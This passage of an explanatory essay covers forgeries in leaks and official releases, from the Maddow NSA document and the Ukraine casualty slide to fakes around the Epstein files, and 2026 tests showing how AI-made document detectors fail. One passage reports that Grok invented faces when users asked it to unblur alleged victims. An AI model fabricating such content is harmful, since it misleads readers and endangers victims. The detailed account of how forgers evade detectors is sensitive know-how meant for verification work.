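The name was the best of these clues, since real offices also make spelling mistakes. Officials could also answer a question about naming without seeing the page. According to Raw Story, Maddow said that most people qualified to authenticate such a document would refuse to look at it, in case it was real. But a newsroom that relies on one insider's opinion alone could drop a true story. On 24 May, a contractor whom The Intercept had consulted about the genuine report called it a fake, according to emptywheel's *Which Was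 a More Sensitive Open Secret*.

Maddow's staff also found traces of The Intercept's document on the page. Many colour laser printers add a pattern of tiny yellow dots to everything they print. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, traces the practice to secret agreements between governments and printer makers, originally meant to help investigate counterfeit money. In the Xerox pattern that EFF decoded, the dots form a grid in which each column stands for a number, such as the minute of printing or part of the printer's serial number. Each row is worth a power of two, so a column with dots in the 16 and 4 rows means 20.

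Robert Graham, the security researcher who later verified the Biden email, decoded the dots on The Intercept's scan the day it appeared. They encoded model number 54, serial number 29535218 and a printing time of 6:20 a.m. on 9 May 2017. Washington Post reporters tried the method and got the same result, according to The Salt Lake Tribune (2017).

Maddow's document seemed to have the same dots as The Intercept's scan, and a crease in the same place. Anyone who decoded the dots without knowing about the scan would have identified a real printer and a plausible date, and might well have trusted the document more. The dots suggested forgery only because the genuine page was public. Even then they were not quite proof, because a leaker who printed two reports in the same minute and folded them together could have produced matching dots and similar creases.

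### A file date that belonged to the template

The strongest evidence was the file's creation time, but Maddow misread it. The time was about three and a half hours before The Intercept published its article, so she suggested that the forger might have had the NSA report before the public did, which would have pointed to somebody in the government or at The Intercept. She acknowledged that the time could have been changed. The blog emptywheel at first accepted the theory and concluded that the number of possible suspects was "rather small".

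According to the Washington Free Beacon (2017), Greenwald replied the next day that The Intercept's own file had the same creation time as the forgery, down to the second. Staff had uploaded that file hours before the article ran. The forger had evidently downloaded it after publication and replaced the text, which left the original creation date in place. A new file made at a random moment that week would have had about a one in 600,000 chance of matching to the second.

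Greenwald had a motive to defend his publication, but anyone with both files could check the match, and emptywheel credits a Twitter user with pointing it out as well. His other evidence is harder to test. He said The Intercept had spoken to the forger, who claimed to have done the work in ten minutes. He also said BuzzFeed had received nearly the same document and immediately taken it for a joke.

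The forged file's timestamp was accurate, but it came from the template. Greenwald complained that MSNBC had not asked The Intercept for comment before the broadcast. He had a point, because Maddow's staff had correctly identified the template, and The Intercept, which had made it, could have explained the timestamp at once.

Maddow also suspected a trap meant to discredit reporting on Trump and Russia, as the Killian memos had discredited CBS's story about George W. Bush. Her suspicion was reasonable, but it lost most of its support once it became clear that anyone with an internet connection could have made the forgery.

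### What happened when The Intercept asked the NSA

The Intercept had earlier faced the opposite problem when it received a genuine report by post from an unknown sender. The Intercept (2020) later described verifying the report as "fraught with risk", because its reporters could not ask the source anything.

On 30 May 2017 The Intercept told the NSA about its planned story and gave the agency a copy of the report. *Criminal Complaint* (Garrick, 2017), an FBI agent's sworn statement, describes what followed. The agency confirmed that the report was its own. It also noticed that the pages seemed to have been folded or creased, which suggested that someone had printed them and carried them out by hand. Its records showed that six people had printed the report, and a search of their desk computers showed that only one of them, Reality Winner, had exchanged emails with The Intercept.

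Winner, a contractor at an agency site in Georgia, admitted to the FBI on 3 June that she had mailed the report, and she was in custody before the article appeared. She later pleaded guilty and was sentenced to five years and three months, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Federal Government Contractor Sentenced for Removing and Transmitting Classified Materials*.

The agency already had its own printing records, though it may have used the yellow dots to confirm its suspicions. Many people believe the dots gave Winner away, but EFF pointed out that Garrick never mentions them, and emptywheel found nothing about them elsewhere in the official record.

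It is harder to say how much The Intercept's copy contributed to Winner's arrest. Its editor-in-chief, Betsy Reed, admitted in The Intercept (2017) that the newsroom's practices had fallen short. Three years later The Intercept denied that its errors had caused the arrest, and quoted a Washington Post judgment that Winner's own mistakes would probably have been enough. That is partly convincing, because Winner had emailed The Intercept about its podcast from her work computer in March, and that email would have existed whatever the reporters did. But the creases led the agency to its printing records, which cut the list of suspects to six. Without the creases, it would probably have had to start with everyone who had opened the report.

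Reed also argued that checking sensitive material with the institution concerned always carries some risk to the source. A reporter can reduce the risk by describing the document or reading passages aloud, which doesn't reveal creases or dots. The check is then weaker, because the issuer can confirm the wording but can't examine the page, and the issuer can still search its logs. Clearstream might have lied about its accounts to protect itself, while the NSA told The Intercept's reporters the truth and used their question to find their source.

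### Two death tolls on one slide

Jack Teixeira, an intelligence analyst in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, shared secret documents with about 30 people on a private server on Discord, a chat platform popular with gamers, between late 2022 and mid-March 2023. Members later copied some to other servers. Bellingcat found that more than 30 documents appeared on a server for fans of a YouTuber on 1 and 2 March, and that ten of these appeared on a server about the game Minecraft on 4 March (Tyshchenko, 2023, *Leaked US documents on Ukraine could have been posted in winter*).

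On 5 April somebody posted several of the documents on 4chan. A few hours later a pro-Russian channel on the messaging app Telegram, Donbass Devushka, posted four images and then a fifth. Only one image appeared in both places, a map of Ukraine with a panel of estimated losses, and the numbers on the panel differed. Snopes (2023) and Fortune (2023), which carried an Associated Press report, give these figures:

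| Killed in action | Copy on 4chan | Copy on Telegram |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainians | 16,000–17,500 | 61,000–71,500 |
| Russians | 35,500–43,500 | 16,000–17,500 |

The editor seems to have used only digits that were already on the slide. Aric Toler of Bellingcat noticed that the new Ukrainian figures are the old ones with two digits swapped, so that 16 became 61 and 17.5 became 71.5. The new Russian figures are the old Ukrainian ones. The original slide showed Russia losing more than twice as many soldiers as Ukraine, while the altered one showed Ukraine losing four times as many as Russia. The Grayzone, an American website, reported the four-to-one ratio as the most notable finding in the leak.

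### How the order of the copies came out

Toler also found the Minecraft post, and reporters from Vice confirmed it by looking at the server. The ten documents there included all seven that had appeared on 4chan or Telegram, and the slide among them had the lower Ukrainian figures. That version had therefore been online for a month before the other appeared.

This doesn't quite settle which version is genuine, since somebody could have altered the slide before 4 March and an unaltered copy could have surfaced later on Telegram. That is very unlikely, because Bellingcat found signs of digital manipulation in the Telegram image, the people on the Minecraft server had no apparent reason to lower the figure for Ukraine's losses, and almost nobody saw what they had posted for a month.

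A second leaked document also supports the lower figures. Cyprus Mail (2023), carrying a Reuters report, describes a US Defense Intelligence Agency table that put Ukraine's dead at 15,500 to 17,500 and its wounded at 109,000 to 113,500. Those add up exactly to the table's totals of 124,500 and 131,000, whereas 71,500 dead would make the upper total 185,000. The table came from the same leak, so it is not independent evidence that the leak as a whole was genuine. But anyone who lowered the slide's figures in March would also have had to change this table to match.

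The editor's identity is unknown. Thomas Rid, a Johns Hopkins professor who studies state-backed information operations, told CNN that he doubted it was a professional Russian operation, because intelligence agencies that falsify a document don't usually let the unedited version out as well. But the editor didn't control the release of the genuine slide. It was already on Discord, and the editor may not have known that. Publishing both versions also doesn't rule out a state, as the Open Society Foundations' papers had shown in 2016. The crude editing is better evidence for Rid's view.

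### A plausible false number

Checking the altered slide against public knowledge exposed only one of its two false figures. OPB's *Top-secret Pentagon documents on Ukraine war appear on social media* (2023), an early report by the broadcaster NPR, noted that people considered about 71,000 Ukrainian deaths plausible. The Russian figure looked wrong because it was far below what American officials had said publicly.

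The invented Ukrainian number may have been closer to the truth than the real estimate. A news article in a hearing record from U.S. Congress (2024) reported that, some months after the leak, several US officials put Ukraine's dead at about 70,000, though others thought the number could be lower. Months of further fighting explain part of the difference, and the article also reported that Ukraine was reluctant to disclose its losses even to Washington. The altered slide was still false, because it misstated what the Pentagon believed on 1 March 2023.

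Forgers can still exploit uncertainty about Ukraine's losses, because a reporter can't reject an invented figure as absurd when serious estimates are so far apart. DFRLab's *Pro-Kremlin actors seed narratives to undermine Western military aid to Ukraine* (2025) describes Telegram posts from August 2025 in which supposed hacktivists claimed to have data on Ukraine's real losses. By then President Volodymyr Zelenskyy had given a figure of 46,000 dead, while The Economist had estimated 60,000 to 100,000 a year earlier.

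### "Doctored", but which ones?

Officials suggested forgery from the start, and they were right about one slide. On 6 April 2023 the New York Times reported the leak and said military analysts believed somebody had changed the casualty figures, possibly as part of a Russian disinformation effort, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Classified US and NATO documents detailing preparations for Ukrainian offensive leaked* (2023). Three US officials told Reuters anonymously that Russia or its supporters were probably behind the leak itself, DW reported, but Teixeira's arrest a week later showed that they were wrong. The altered slide made their guess easier to believe, although whoever altered it need not have leaked anything.

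The Ukrainian government went much further. According to The Moscow Times (2023), Mykhailo Podolyak, an adviser in Zelenskyy's office, called the materials "photoshopped", and Kyiv said the leak rested on "a large amount of fictitious information". The government had an obvious reason to dismiss the papers, which concerned its planned counteroffensive. The Washington Times (2023) reported that Ukrainian officials believed the documents were forged. It treated the authenticity of the whole set as an open question, but allowed that the underlying papers might be genuine.

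On 10 April John Kirby, the White House national security spokesman, said that at least some of the papers "have been doctored", but would not say which. The Associated Press report that quoted him gave the altered death tolls without the originals, as Check Your Fact's *Did The Leaked Pentagon Documents Show Ukraine Suffered 71,000 Dead?* (2023) pointed out. CNN had reported three days earlier that a researcher had found an older version of the slide, but readers of the Associated Press report would not have learned that one suspect number already had a known correction.

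Kirby may have been vague on purpose, because singling out the slide would have implied that the remaining documents, about a hundred by The Moscow Times's count, were genuine. The US government was in the best position to say what was false, but it had a good reason not to. The effect on the press seems to have been short-lived. Reporters kept publishing stories from the documents, and by 13 April Snopes considered them "by and large" authentic. The effect might have lasted longer if nobody had found the Minecraft post.

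### Deleting a leak also deletes the evidence

The Intercept's scan gave the forger of the document sent to Maddow the layout, security markings, crease and printer dots of a real NSA report. A typed transcript would have revealed almost none of these details, and not the dots. But readers would have had to trust The Intercept's account of the document, and Maddow's staff would have had no published page to compare with the one they received.

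In Maddow's case the forger had replaced all the text, so comparing the wording would have revealed little, and the useful evidence was what the forger had left unchanged. Generative editing threatens this kind of evidence most, because a model can redraw a whole page instead of altering the published one. It would have helped the forger of the casualty slide much less, because the true numbers were on another website, however well the false ones matched the typeface.

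That protection depends on the older copy surviving. Biden administration officials were trying to get the documents removed from social media while reporters worked to establish what the genuine slide said. Teixeira's private server was already gone, and the copies on the YouTuber's server disappeared on 7 April. If the Minecraft post had disappeared before Toler found it, the false slide would probably still have been on Telegram.

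## The Epstein files, 2025–2026: fakes inside and around an official release

Aric Toler needed some luck to find the true casualty slide on a gaming server, but anyone can look up a supposed page from the Epstein files on a US government website, where the Justice Department has published nearly 3.5 million numbered pages. These papers about Jeffrey Epstein are an official release, not a leak, but people have attached forgeries to them much as they do to leaks, because readers expect to find secrets there.

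### What the department released

The Epstein Files Transparency Act, which Donald Trump signed on 19 November 2025, ordered the Department of Justice to publish its unclassified records on Epstein and his associate Ghislaine Maxwell. On 19 December the department told Congress that it was producing "hundreds of thousands of pages" (Department of Justice, 2025). *A case study in PDF forensics* (Wyatt, 2025), an article for the PDF Association, an industry body, found only 9,659 pages in that day's main download. On 30 January 2026 the department added more than 3 million pages, with over 2,000 videos and 180,000 images.

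When the Department of Justice announced the January release, it warned that the collection might contain "fake or falsely submitted images, documents or videos", because it had included everything relevant that the public had sent to the FBI. An item's presence in the collection therefore shows only that the government had it. The department did not list the items it doubted, but it did dismiss some claims about Trump as false, arguing that his opponents would already have used anything credible. This argument relies on a guess about his opponents rather than a finding about the documents.

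### A forged letter from the jail's mail room

On 23 December 2025 the Justice Department released a handwritten letter signed "J. Epstein" and addressed to Larry Nassar, a former US gymnastics team doctor and convicted sex offender. The writer mentioned "our president", who at the time was Trump. Axios' *Epstein letter to Larry Nassar is fake, Justice Department says* (2025) notes that the letter briefly seemed one of the strongest links yet between Trump and Epstein.

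The department first said it was looking into the letter. At 3:27 that afternoon it announced that the FBI had confirmed the letter was fake, according to Lead Stories' *DoJ DENIES Epstein Letter To Larry Nassar Mentioning 'Our President' Is Real* (2025). The handwriting did not appear to match Epstein's. The envelope had a Northern Virginia postmark dated three days after Epstein died in a New York jail. The return address lacked the jail's name and his inmate number, which outgoing mail must have.

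Readers can check some of this against another document in the release. The FBI's *Request for Laboratory Examinations*, from 2020, records that the letter came back to the jail as undeliverable and that a jail officer phoned the FBI about it on 25 September 2019. It gives the postmark as 13 August 2019 and the return address as "J. Epstein", "Manhattan Correctional", "NYC NY 10007". The department therefore overstated one point, because the sender did name a jail. The name was wrong, since Epstein was in the Metropolitan Correctional Center. An inmate might make that mistake, but a stranger is more likely to.

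The place on the postmark is better evidence than the date. Epstein died on a Saturday, and a letter he posted late that week could have been postmarked the following Tuesday. But a letter from Manhattan to a prison in Arizona would not normally pass through Northern Virginia.

The handwriting is harder to assess. The FBI asked its laboratory to compare the letter with samples from Epstein's cell, but FOX 2 Detroit's *Unanswered questions as DOJ refutes letter to child predator Larry Nassar* (2025) found that nobody had released a result and that the bureau referred questions back to the Justice Department. CNN (2025) noted that the department had not attributed its conclusion to that comparison.

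The department also answers to the president, whom the letter mentions, so its denial alone would be as doubtful as Clearstream's. But the FBI recorded the postmark and return address five years before the letter became public, when nobody had anything to gain from inventing them. The letter is almost certainly a forgery, regardless of what, if anything, the laboratory found.

Nobody in August 2019 could have foreseen a law passed in 2025, so the forger was not trying to taint a release. The letter reached the archive through an honest chain of custody, from the jail's mail room to the FBI's evidence store, but that chain began only after the forgery. According to NOTUS, the department did not say who might have written the letter. AlterNet's *Trump 'love for young girls' suicide letter considered a fake* (2025) opens with a correction, because the outlet had first reported the letter as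 real. Checking the official collection would not have prevented the mistake, because the letter was in it.

Narativ's commentary *Two Fakes in Four Days* argues that a paralegal could have caught the letter in five minutes. At that rate, checking all 10,593 PDFs in the batch that held the letter would have taken about 880 hours, or less than two hours for each of the more than 500 people who reviewed the files. But according to the Department of Justice's letter to Congress, *Epstein Files Transparency Act* (2026), the reviewers spent virtually all their time on protecting victims' identities.

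### Fakes that borrowed the release

The January release prompted many AI-generated images. Some showed Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, as a boy with Epstein and Mamdani's mother, the film director Mira Nair. *Dismantling the AI-generated Epstein 'connections'*, a European Broadcasting Union newsletter, traces them to a self-described parody account on X that marks its pictures "DFF". Google's checking tool confirmed that Google's models had made them. The official files mention Nair once, in a 2009 email about a party for one of her films. This makes the fakes more persuasive, because a reader who searches the files for her name will find that email.

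Other fakes also came with a true detail. A picture of the German politician Friedrich Merz with Epstein circulated with the date of a real event, an investor day held by the financial company BlackRock on 17 June 2014. Lead Stories' *Image Is NOT Real Photo Of Merz And Epstein* (2026) found no evidence that both men attended, and Merz did not join BlackRock until later. DW's *AI fakes distort claims on Epstein files* (2026) describes a video that animated a genuine 1997 photograph of Trump and Epstein and added people who were not in it. A reverse image search found the original photograph, which served as the reference copy. Lead Stories (2026) examined another video that mixed AI images with authentic, widely published photographs, much as a tainted leak mixes forged and genuine files.

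The EBU newsletter also mentions doctored screenshots of emails between Elon Musk and Maxwell, which are closer to the forged papers in earlier leaks. A reader can test them by searching the collection for a distinctive phrase. But most of the official copies are page images made searchable by error-prone text recognition, so a search may find nothing only because the software misread a word.

### Looking up the number

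On 2 September 2026 a post on X showed a fake photo of Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, with Epstein, and gave a case number, C-2012-0781, and a document number, D-2012-15427. *FAKE Photo Shows Ursula von der Leyen With Jeffrey Epstein* (Tereszcuk, 2026) found neither number in a search of the department's collection. OpenAI's checking tool also detected a hidden watermark showing that OpenAI's software had made the image. The image appears to have started on Facebook, with a visible label marking it as AI content.

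The invented numbers also had the wrong format. Lawyers number every page of a large set of papers, and the numbers in this release consist of "EFTA", the initials of the act, followed by eight digits. A more careful forger can copy the format, and Lead Stories' *Macron Did NOT Post FABRICATED Video Appearing To Show Epstein Kissing Melania* (2026) describes a parody image with a serial number in a similar style. Searching the release for the number still exposes such a fake, because the search finds either no page or a different one, and nobody outside the department can add a page to its website. The department had also published its pages before anyone asked about a particular fake, whereas Clearstream could have chosen its answer to suit the question.

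Image quality makes no difference when checking whether a picture is in the official release. In February 2026, several AI detectors failed to flag a fake photograph of Trump and Epstein as likely AI (Tereszcuk 2026, *FAKE Photo Shows Donald Trump And Jeffrey Epstein With Young Girls*). The post that spread it presented it as part of the files, but the files did not contain it.

A careless search can also make a genuine page look invented. Each page has its own number, and each file is named after the number of its first page. The FBI's request about the Nassar letter begins at EFTA00035759, so a search for a file called EFTA00035760, the number of the request's second page, may find nothing. Wyatt misread the gaps between file names as missing files and inferred that at least 5,879 PDFs remained unreleased. But the last file name in that download was EFTA00009664, and the 9,659 pages he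 counted fill almost the whole range. The FBI's request also has an older number on each page, starting with SDNY_00017823, so a cropped screenshot of a genuine page may show a number that doesn't begin with "EFTA".

If a search of the release does not find a page, the page did not come from the release, but it may still be genuine. The department identified more than 6 million pages as potentially relevant and published about 3.5 million. It left out pages in foreign languages and files that its software could not load, and it withheld or blacked out some 200,000 pages as legally privileged. The collection can therefore lack real Epstein documents, possibly including some of the Yahoo emails that Bloomberg News checked.

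### Files that vanish, return or hide something

Sisak and Caruso (2025) reported that at least 16 files disappeared from the DOJ's website within a day of the first release. Fortune (2025) identified one as EFTA00000468, a photograph of a desk with several pictures on it, including one of Trump. Its existence was easy to prove because MSN had downloaded it within hours and used it to illustrate an article (Lead Stories, 2025).

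The sixteen files were about one in 250 of the PDFs released that day, so a file picked at random was unlikely to be removed. An embarrassing file would be at greater risk if officials were removing files because they were embarrassing, and a hoaxer can always claim that the department withdrew the evidence. The sensible reply is to ask for a copy that somebody else saved, with its number. Somebody will probably have saved any page worth arguing about.

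Files can also reappear or be added later. In January a spreadsheet of unverified allegations about Trump and others went offline for a time, and the department blamed "overload", according to Michigan Public (2026). In March the department added FBI interview summaries that it said it had mistaken for duplicates. A fact-checker who reports that a page is not in the files should therefore give the date of the search, as Tereszcuk did in February.

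Volunteers run searchable copies of the collection, which could help to settle disputes about missing files. But some of the files expose survivors, and Epstein Exposed, one of these sites, describes how the people who run them share lists of files to block. They are right to do this, even though it removes a reference copy. A site could still publish a hash of each blocked file, so that someone who already had a copy could confirm that it was unaltered without the site showing the contents. LMG Security's *The Epstein Files* (2026) recommends comparing hashes and checking whether a file has been withdrawn or reissued. It also warns of phishing sites that pose as Epstein archives, so a searcher needs to confirm that a site is genuine before relying on its hashes.

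Readers can't use the public copy to refute a claim about what is under a black box. DW found X users asking Grok, the platform's chatbot, to reveal the blurred faces of alleged victims, and one request had more than 17.6 million views. The AI model cannot recover a face from a blurred image, so it invents one. Claims about hidden text are more believable, because people have copied words from beneath some of the department's black boxes. LMG Security links this failure to the December release, but Wyatt found that the widely shared examples he investigated came from older court papers, and that the text in December's main files had been properly removed. He traced one newspaper's picture by its number to EFTA00005855, which had no text under the redactions.

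The department admitted its reviewers probably applied redactions inconsistently. It also said it had not blacked out politicians, but NPR found Trump's face blacked out in a news article in the release. Two official copies of the same document may therefore differ, so a name missing from one is not in itself a sign of forgery.

### Leaked FBI notes

Examiners who suspect that a PDF is forged often look for missing metadata or a "scan" too clean to have come from paper. Wyatt found both in the official files. The department had removed almost all the metadata and reduced the photographs to low resolution. Some documents imitate scans, with crisp text and exactly the same tilt on every page. Anyone who applied these tests without knowing where the files came from could easily call them forgeries.

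In August 2026, Rye (2026) used technical traits to argue that leaked files were genuine, in *The Receipts*, a post on the Substack newsletter Document Zero. The files were handwritten notes of FBI interviews that the department had withheld. Rye reported that a Washington Examiner journalist had posted notes online without redactions. The PDFs of the three sets of notes were made with the same software, OpenPDF 3.0.0, and had the same file version, PDF 2.0, and the same US Letter page size. Each had an internal case-management identifier as its title. Rye concluded that the question of authenticity "can almost certainly be put to rest".

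The match is good evidence that one process produced all three files, but a forger who made them in one sitting would also have produced it. An editor could also imitate most of these traits, because OpenPDF is free software and the version, page size and title are ordinary file properties. Wyatt ran two common tools on the official PDFs, and they reported different versions for 3,608 files, so the version number is an uncertain clue. The identifier is the best of the four clues, if outsiders could not have known it.

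Someone who edited a genuine export might not have to imitate anything. The forger of the report sent to Rachel Maddow replaced the original file's text but kept its creation time. Rye also relies on dates from the Justice Department's servers, which are stronger evidence because an outsider can't easily change them. But those dates can't confirm the wording of notes that the department never published.

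The evidence outside the files is better. Serial numbers on the notes matched those of documents known to be missing from the release. Someone who had read the real notes under the department's supervision went through a leaked set with another journalist, and the names, dates and case details matched what they remembered. The Examiner removed the files after an enquiry and called the posting inadvertent, which fits genuine files better than forged ones. The notes are probably genuine, but a person relying on memory could easily miss one altered sentence.

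The department's own copy could show whether the leaked wording is genuine. In August Judge Emmet Sullivan gave the department ten days to produce the missing pages. But its records are not always complete. According to Narativ's *DOJ Still Stonewalling On Epstein Files*, it told the same judge that it could not find an unredacted copy of one of its own draft indictments. If the department does have the notes, a judge could compare them with the leaked copy in private and announce only whether they match, without exposing the person they concern.

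## Tests of software that looks for AI-made documents, 2026

In 2026, researchers tested dozens of AI detectors on documents, with mostly poor results. Journalists might turn to this software when they have no official copy to compare a document with, as with the leaked FBI notes. The detectors did worst on real pages with one small change, the kind of forgery that matters most in a tainted leak. The detectors in these tests look for accidental traces of AI, unlike watermark detectors, which look for a signal the AI company added on purpose.

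### What the older tools look for

*TextShield-R1* (Qu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first document forensics programs identified the type of printer that had produced a page, or compared a scan with a template of the same form. They worked only on scanned pages in a few fixed layouts. Later tools search for parts of a page that have a different history from the rest.

*Leveraging Contrastive Learning for a Similarity-Guided Tampered Document Data Generation Pipeline* (Dhouib, Buscaldi and colleagues, 2026) lists five ways to alter a page image: copying text from elsewhere on the page, pasting text from another page, typing new text, erasing text and filling in the background, and covering text with a patch of blank paper.

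These methods tend to leave marks. A digit copied from elsewhere on the same page matches the original down to the specks of scanner noise, which two real digits never do. A digit from another document brings that document's noise and blur with it, and freshly typed text can have sharper edges than the letters around it. JPEG compression divides an image into squares of eight by eight pixels and throws away fine detail in each, so a pasted piece that was already a JPEG may carry traces of a second grid that doesn't line up with the first.

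An AI editing model generates the new digit together with its surroundings, and many models return a completely new image even when asked to change one number. The noise, blur and compression can then be the same across the page, leaving no seam to detect. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (Das, C and Ramachandra, 2026), a survey of forged identity documents, dates the weakening of the traditional clues to about 2022 to 2024.

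Mareen, Karageorgiou and colleagues found in *TGIF2* that tools for marking the altered area of an image work on edits pasted into the original image but struggle when AI has regenerated the whole image. Tools for recognising regenerated images can't show where the change is. *Can You Find the Edit When Nothing Looks Wrong?* (2026) reports a test of eight published marking tools on photographs edited by four recent AI models. All eight averaged below 0.25 on a scale where 1 means that the marked area matches the edited area exactly, and they did worse when the edit fitted the scene.

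Another weakness of document detectors comes from their training data. The most widely used training set, DocTamper, dates from 2023 and contains copied, pasted and printed-in text, according to *ForensicHub* (2025). It has 120,000 altered training images and no clean ones, so nobody can use it to measure a detector's false alarm rate. A program made all the alterations, and Dhouib and colleagues found that it often mismatched fonts or cut through letters. A detector can therefore do well on DocTamper by learning to spot mistakes that careful human forgers avoid. The two main public collections of forgeries made by people contain fewer than 4,000 altered documents between them. Qu (2026), in *Detect Any AI Counterfeited Text Image*, similarly criticises the data on AI-made text images for covering too few languages, image types and generators.

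### Pages made entirely by AI

*TextFake* (Zhang, Miao and colleagues, June 2026) presents a test set of 20,000 images full of text, such as screenshots, news pages and papers, in 28 languages. Half are real images from news sites, forums and online communities. AI image generators made the other half from written descriptions that matched the real half in topic and in the mix of screens and paper. The researchers removed the metadata and saved every image as a high-quality JPEG so that detectors couldn't rely on the file type. They ran 14 specialised detectors without retraining them, and asked three general AI models to judge the same images.

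None of the 17 programs tested got more than 80% right, where guessing would get 50%. The best, a detector called GAPL, got 79.3% right. It caught 76% of the fakes but also flagged 17.5% of the real images. Most of the others accepted nearly every image as real. Eleven of the 14 specialised detectors caught fewer than a third of the fakes. GPT-5.4 caught 37.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 50.9%, with false alarm rates of 2.6% and 1.2%.

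The 80% ceiling probably applies to only one image generator, OpenAI's GPT Image 2. Yuning Zhang and colleagues report the accuracy of six tools on images from each of four generators. The six figures for GPT Image 2 are identical to those for the whole test, and most of the figures for the other generators are higher. GAPL reached about 86% on each of the other three, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached between 90% and 95%. The tools therefore did better than the headline result suggests, but a forger can choose the generator that is hardest to detect. GPT Image 2 also rendered text best. Software could read back 70% of the names, amounts and similar details in its images, compared with 42% for the weakest generator, and the fakes with the most accurate text were generally the hardest to catch.

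The subject of the image also made a large difference. GPT-5.4 caught 93% of GPT Image 2's pictures of ordinary scenes without text. General models released since this test may do better.

Ordinary handling weakens detectors further. After stronger JPEG compression, a detector called DFFreq went from catching a third of the fakes to catching none. When the researchers added random noise, it flagged almost every image, real or fake. GAPL's accuracy fell to 57% with compression, and to 50% with the wavy pattern that appears when somebody photographs a screen. Leaked pages often go through this kind of handling, because people photograph them, post them and forward them through apps that compress images.

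The file format alone may explain the best result from another test of images full of text. For *TextRich*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 12,095 posters, charts, receipts, tables and screenshots, about half of them made by GPT Image 2. The best detector, NPR, caught 81% of the fakes and classified 89% of all the images correctly. On TextFake, it caught 25% of the fakes. The generated images in TextRich were PNG files, which keep every pixel unchanged, while some of the real ones were JPEGs. After the team compressed the images as moderate-quality JPEGs, NPR's catch rate dropped to nearly zero in all six categories.

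NPR missed almost all the fake tables even before compression. Qwen3.5-27B, a general model the researchers also tried, caught 85% of the fake receipts but only 7% of the fake tables. Forgers have altered tables in past leaks, including account lists, budgets and casualty estimates.

Fraunhofer AISEC's *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* summarises a January 2026 study, done before GPT Image 2, in which image generators copied the look of identity documents but not their materials, fine printing and security features. Some researchers think that people exaggerate the threat from these generators. The missing features help a border guard who can inspect the physical card, but a leaked memo has no hologram and usually reaches its recipient as an image. Even for identity cards, Das and colleagues found that the strongest public AI models, when set for security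 use, let through more than a quarter of synthetic cards.

### Does dense text help or hurt?

Yuning Zhang and colleagues compared accuracy on the 10% of their images with the fewest characters and the 10% with the most. From the first group to the second, the detector Gram-Net fell from 89% to 46%, and GPT-5.4 fell from 90.5% to 72.5%. Only GAPL improved, by a small amount. The researchers' explanation is that many detectors look for faint irregularities in an image's fine detail, and letters consist of fine detail.

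*Beyond Natural Images* (Fu, Yan and colleagues, September 2026) seems to show the opposite, because most of the detectors it compared did better on dense text. The researchers had the same AI models redraw 545 photographs of documents and 545 of other things at the same settings. They set each detector's threshold so that it passed 95% of the real images. Documents were harder overall, as in TextFake. The best detector, DDA, caught 59% of the synthetic documents and 73% of the synthetic natural images. But when the researchers divided the pages into areas by amount of text, DDA caught 63% of the synthetic areas with the densest text and only 45% of those with none. Three of the other four detectors in this comparison also did better on dense text.

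The threshold explains how both findings can be true. A detector gives each image a score, usually between 0 and 1, and flags it if the score is above a threshold, often 0.5. Dense text lowers the scores of both real and synthetic pages. For one detector, B-Free, 95% of real areas without text scored below 0.78, but 95% of real areas with dense text scored below 0.21. Suppose a synthetic area with dense text scores 0.4. A threshold of 0.5 would miss it, although it scores higher than at least 95% of comparable real areas. A fixed threshold therefore misses more fakes as the text gets denser, even though the scores separate real from fake better. When Fu and colleagues went back to a threshold of 0.5, several detectors showed the same decline that TextFake reported.

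Their explanation is convincing for their own detectors, but it probably doesn't account for all of the TextFake results. Average precision measures how well a detector ranks fakes above real images whatever the threshold, and guessing would score about 50 on TextFake. Thirteen of the 14 specialised detectors scored 76 or less, so a better threshold would have helped them only to a limited extent. The materials also differ, since four fifths of TextFake consists of screenshots and the September comparison used only photographed paper.

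A newsroom with a large leak could use this finding by setting the threshold from the leak's own genuine pages, since there would be hundreds from the same office, often from the same scanner. A few forgeries among them would hardly change the threshold. The newsroom would need a separate threshold for each kind of page.

The newsroom would also have to check which part of the page the software examines. Many detectors examine only a square from the middle, so they may miss a changed total at the foot of a page. Fu and colleagues scored 25 squares on each synthetic image. The highest score exceeded the middle square's score by an average of 0.33 on documents and 0.24 on natural images.

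### One changed figure on a real page

All of those results are for images that a model generated or redrew in full. Fu and colleagues also built a larger test, AIGDoc, with 27,000 AI-made document images. It includes photographed documents in which an AI model changed an amount, a date or a key term, and similar edits to "born-digital" pages, which were made in software and have never been on paper. The researchers tested nine published detectors and three of their own, one of which they trained on documents. The table gives accuracy for seven of the test's 17 parts. Each part has equal numbers of real and AI-made images, so random guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

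| AI-made images | Best of nine published detectors | Detector trained on documents |
|---|---|---|
| Whole pages, GPT Image 2 | 74% | 84% |
| Whole pages, Nano Banana 2 (Google) | 66% | 61% |
| Edited photographs, Seedream 4.5 (ByteDance) | 99% | 99.5% |
| Edited photographs, FLUX.2 Klein (Black Forest Labs) | 52% | 84% |
| Edited photographs, Nano Banana 2 | 55% | 61% |
| Edited born-digital pages, Qwen-Image-Edit (Alibaba) | 50% | 66% |
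| Edited born-digital pages, Nano Banana 2 | 51% | 50% |

The middle column overstates how well a published detector would do on a real leak, because the best detector varies by row and nobody checking a leak knows which generator the forger used. Over the whole test, the best published detector averaged 70% and the one trained on documents averaged 85%. Training on documents helped overall, but it made no difference on born-digital pages edited with Nano Banana 2, and many leaked files are born-digital.

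The 99% on Seedream's edits is probably misleading as well. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) reports that 14 detectors and two commercial services were mostly reacting to a faint trace that an AI model leaves across the whole image, including the parts it wasn't asked to change. When only the edited area was synthetic, their accuracy fell towards chance. The accuracy of 153 human participants also fell, from 64% to 56%. If a detector finds a changed date only because the model redrew the entire page, its score is weak evidence of how well it would work on pages where everything except the date is original.

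Some detectors did much worse than guessing on the born-digital pages. B-Free classified 17.5% of the images correctly in the Nano Banana 2 test. Half of those images were unedited, so it must have flagged at least 65% of the real pages as AI-made. A newsroom that ran B-Free on ordinary office PDFs would see most of them flagged as fake.

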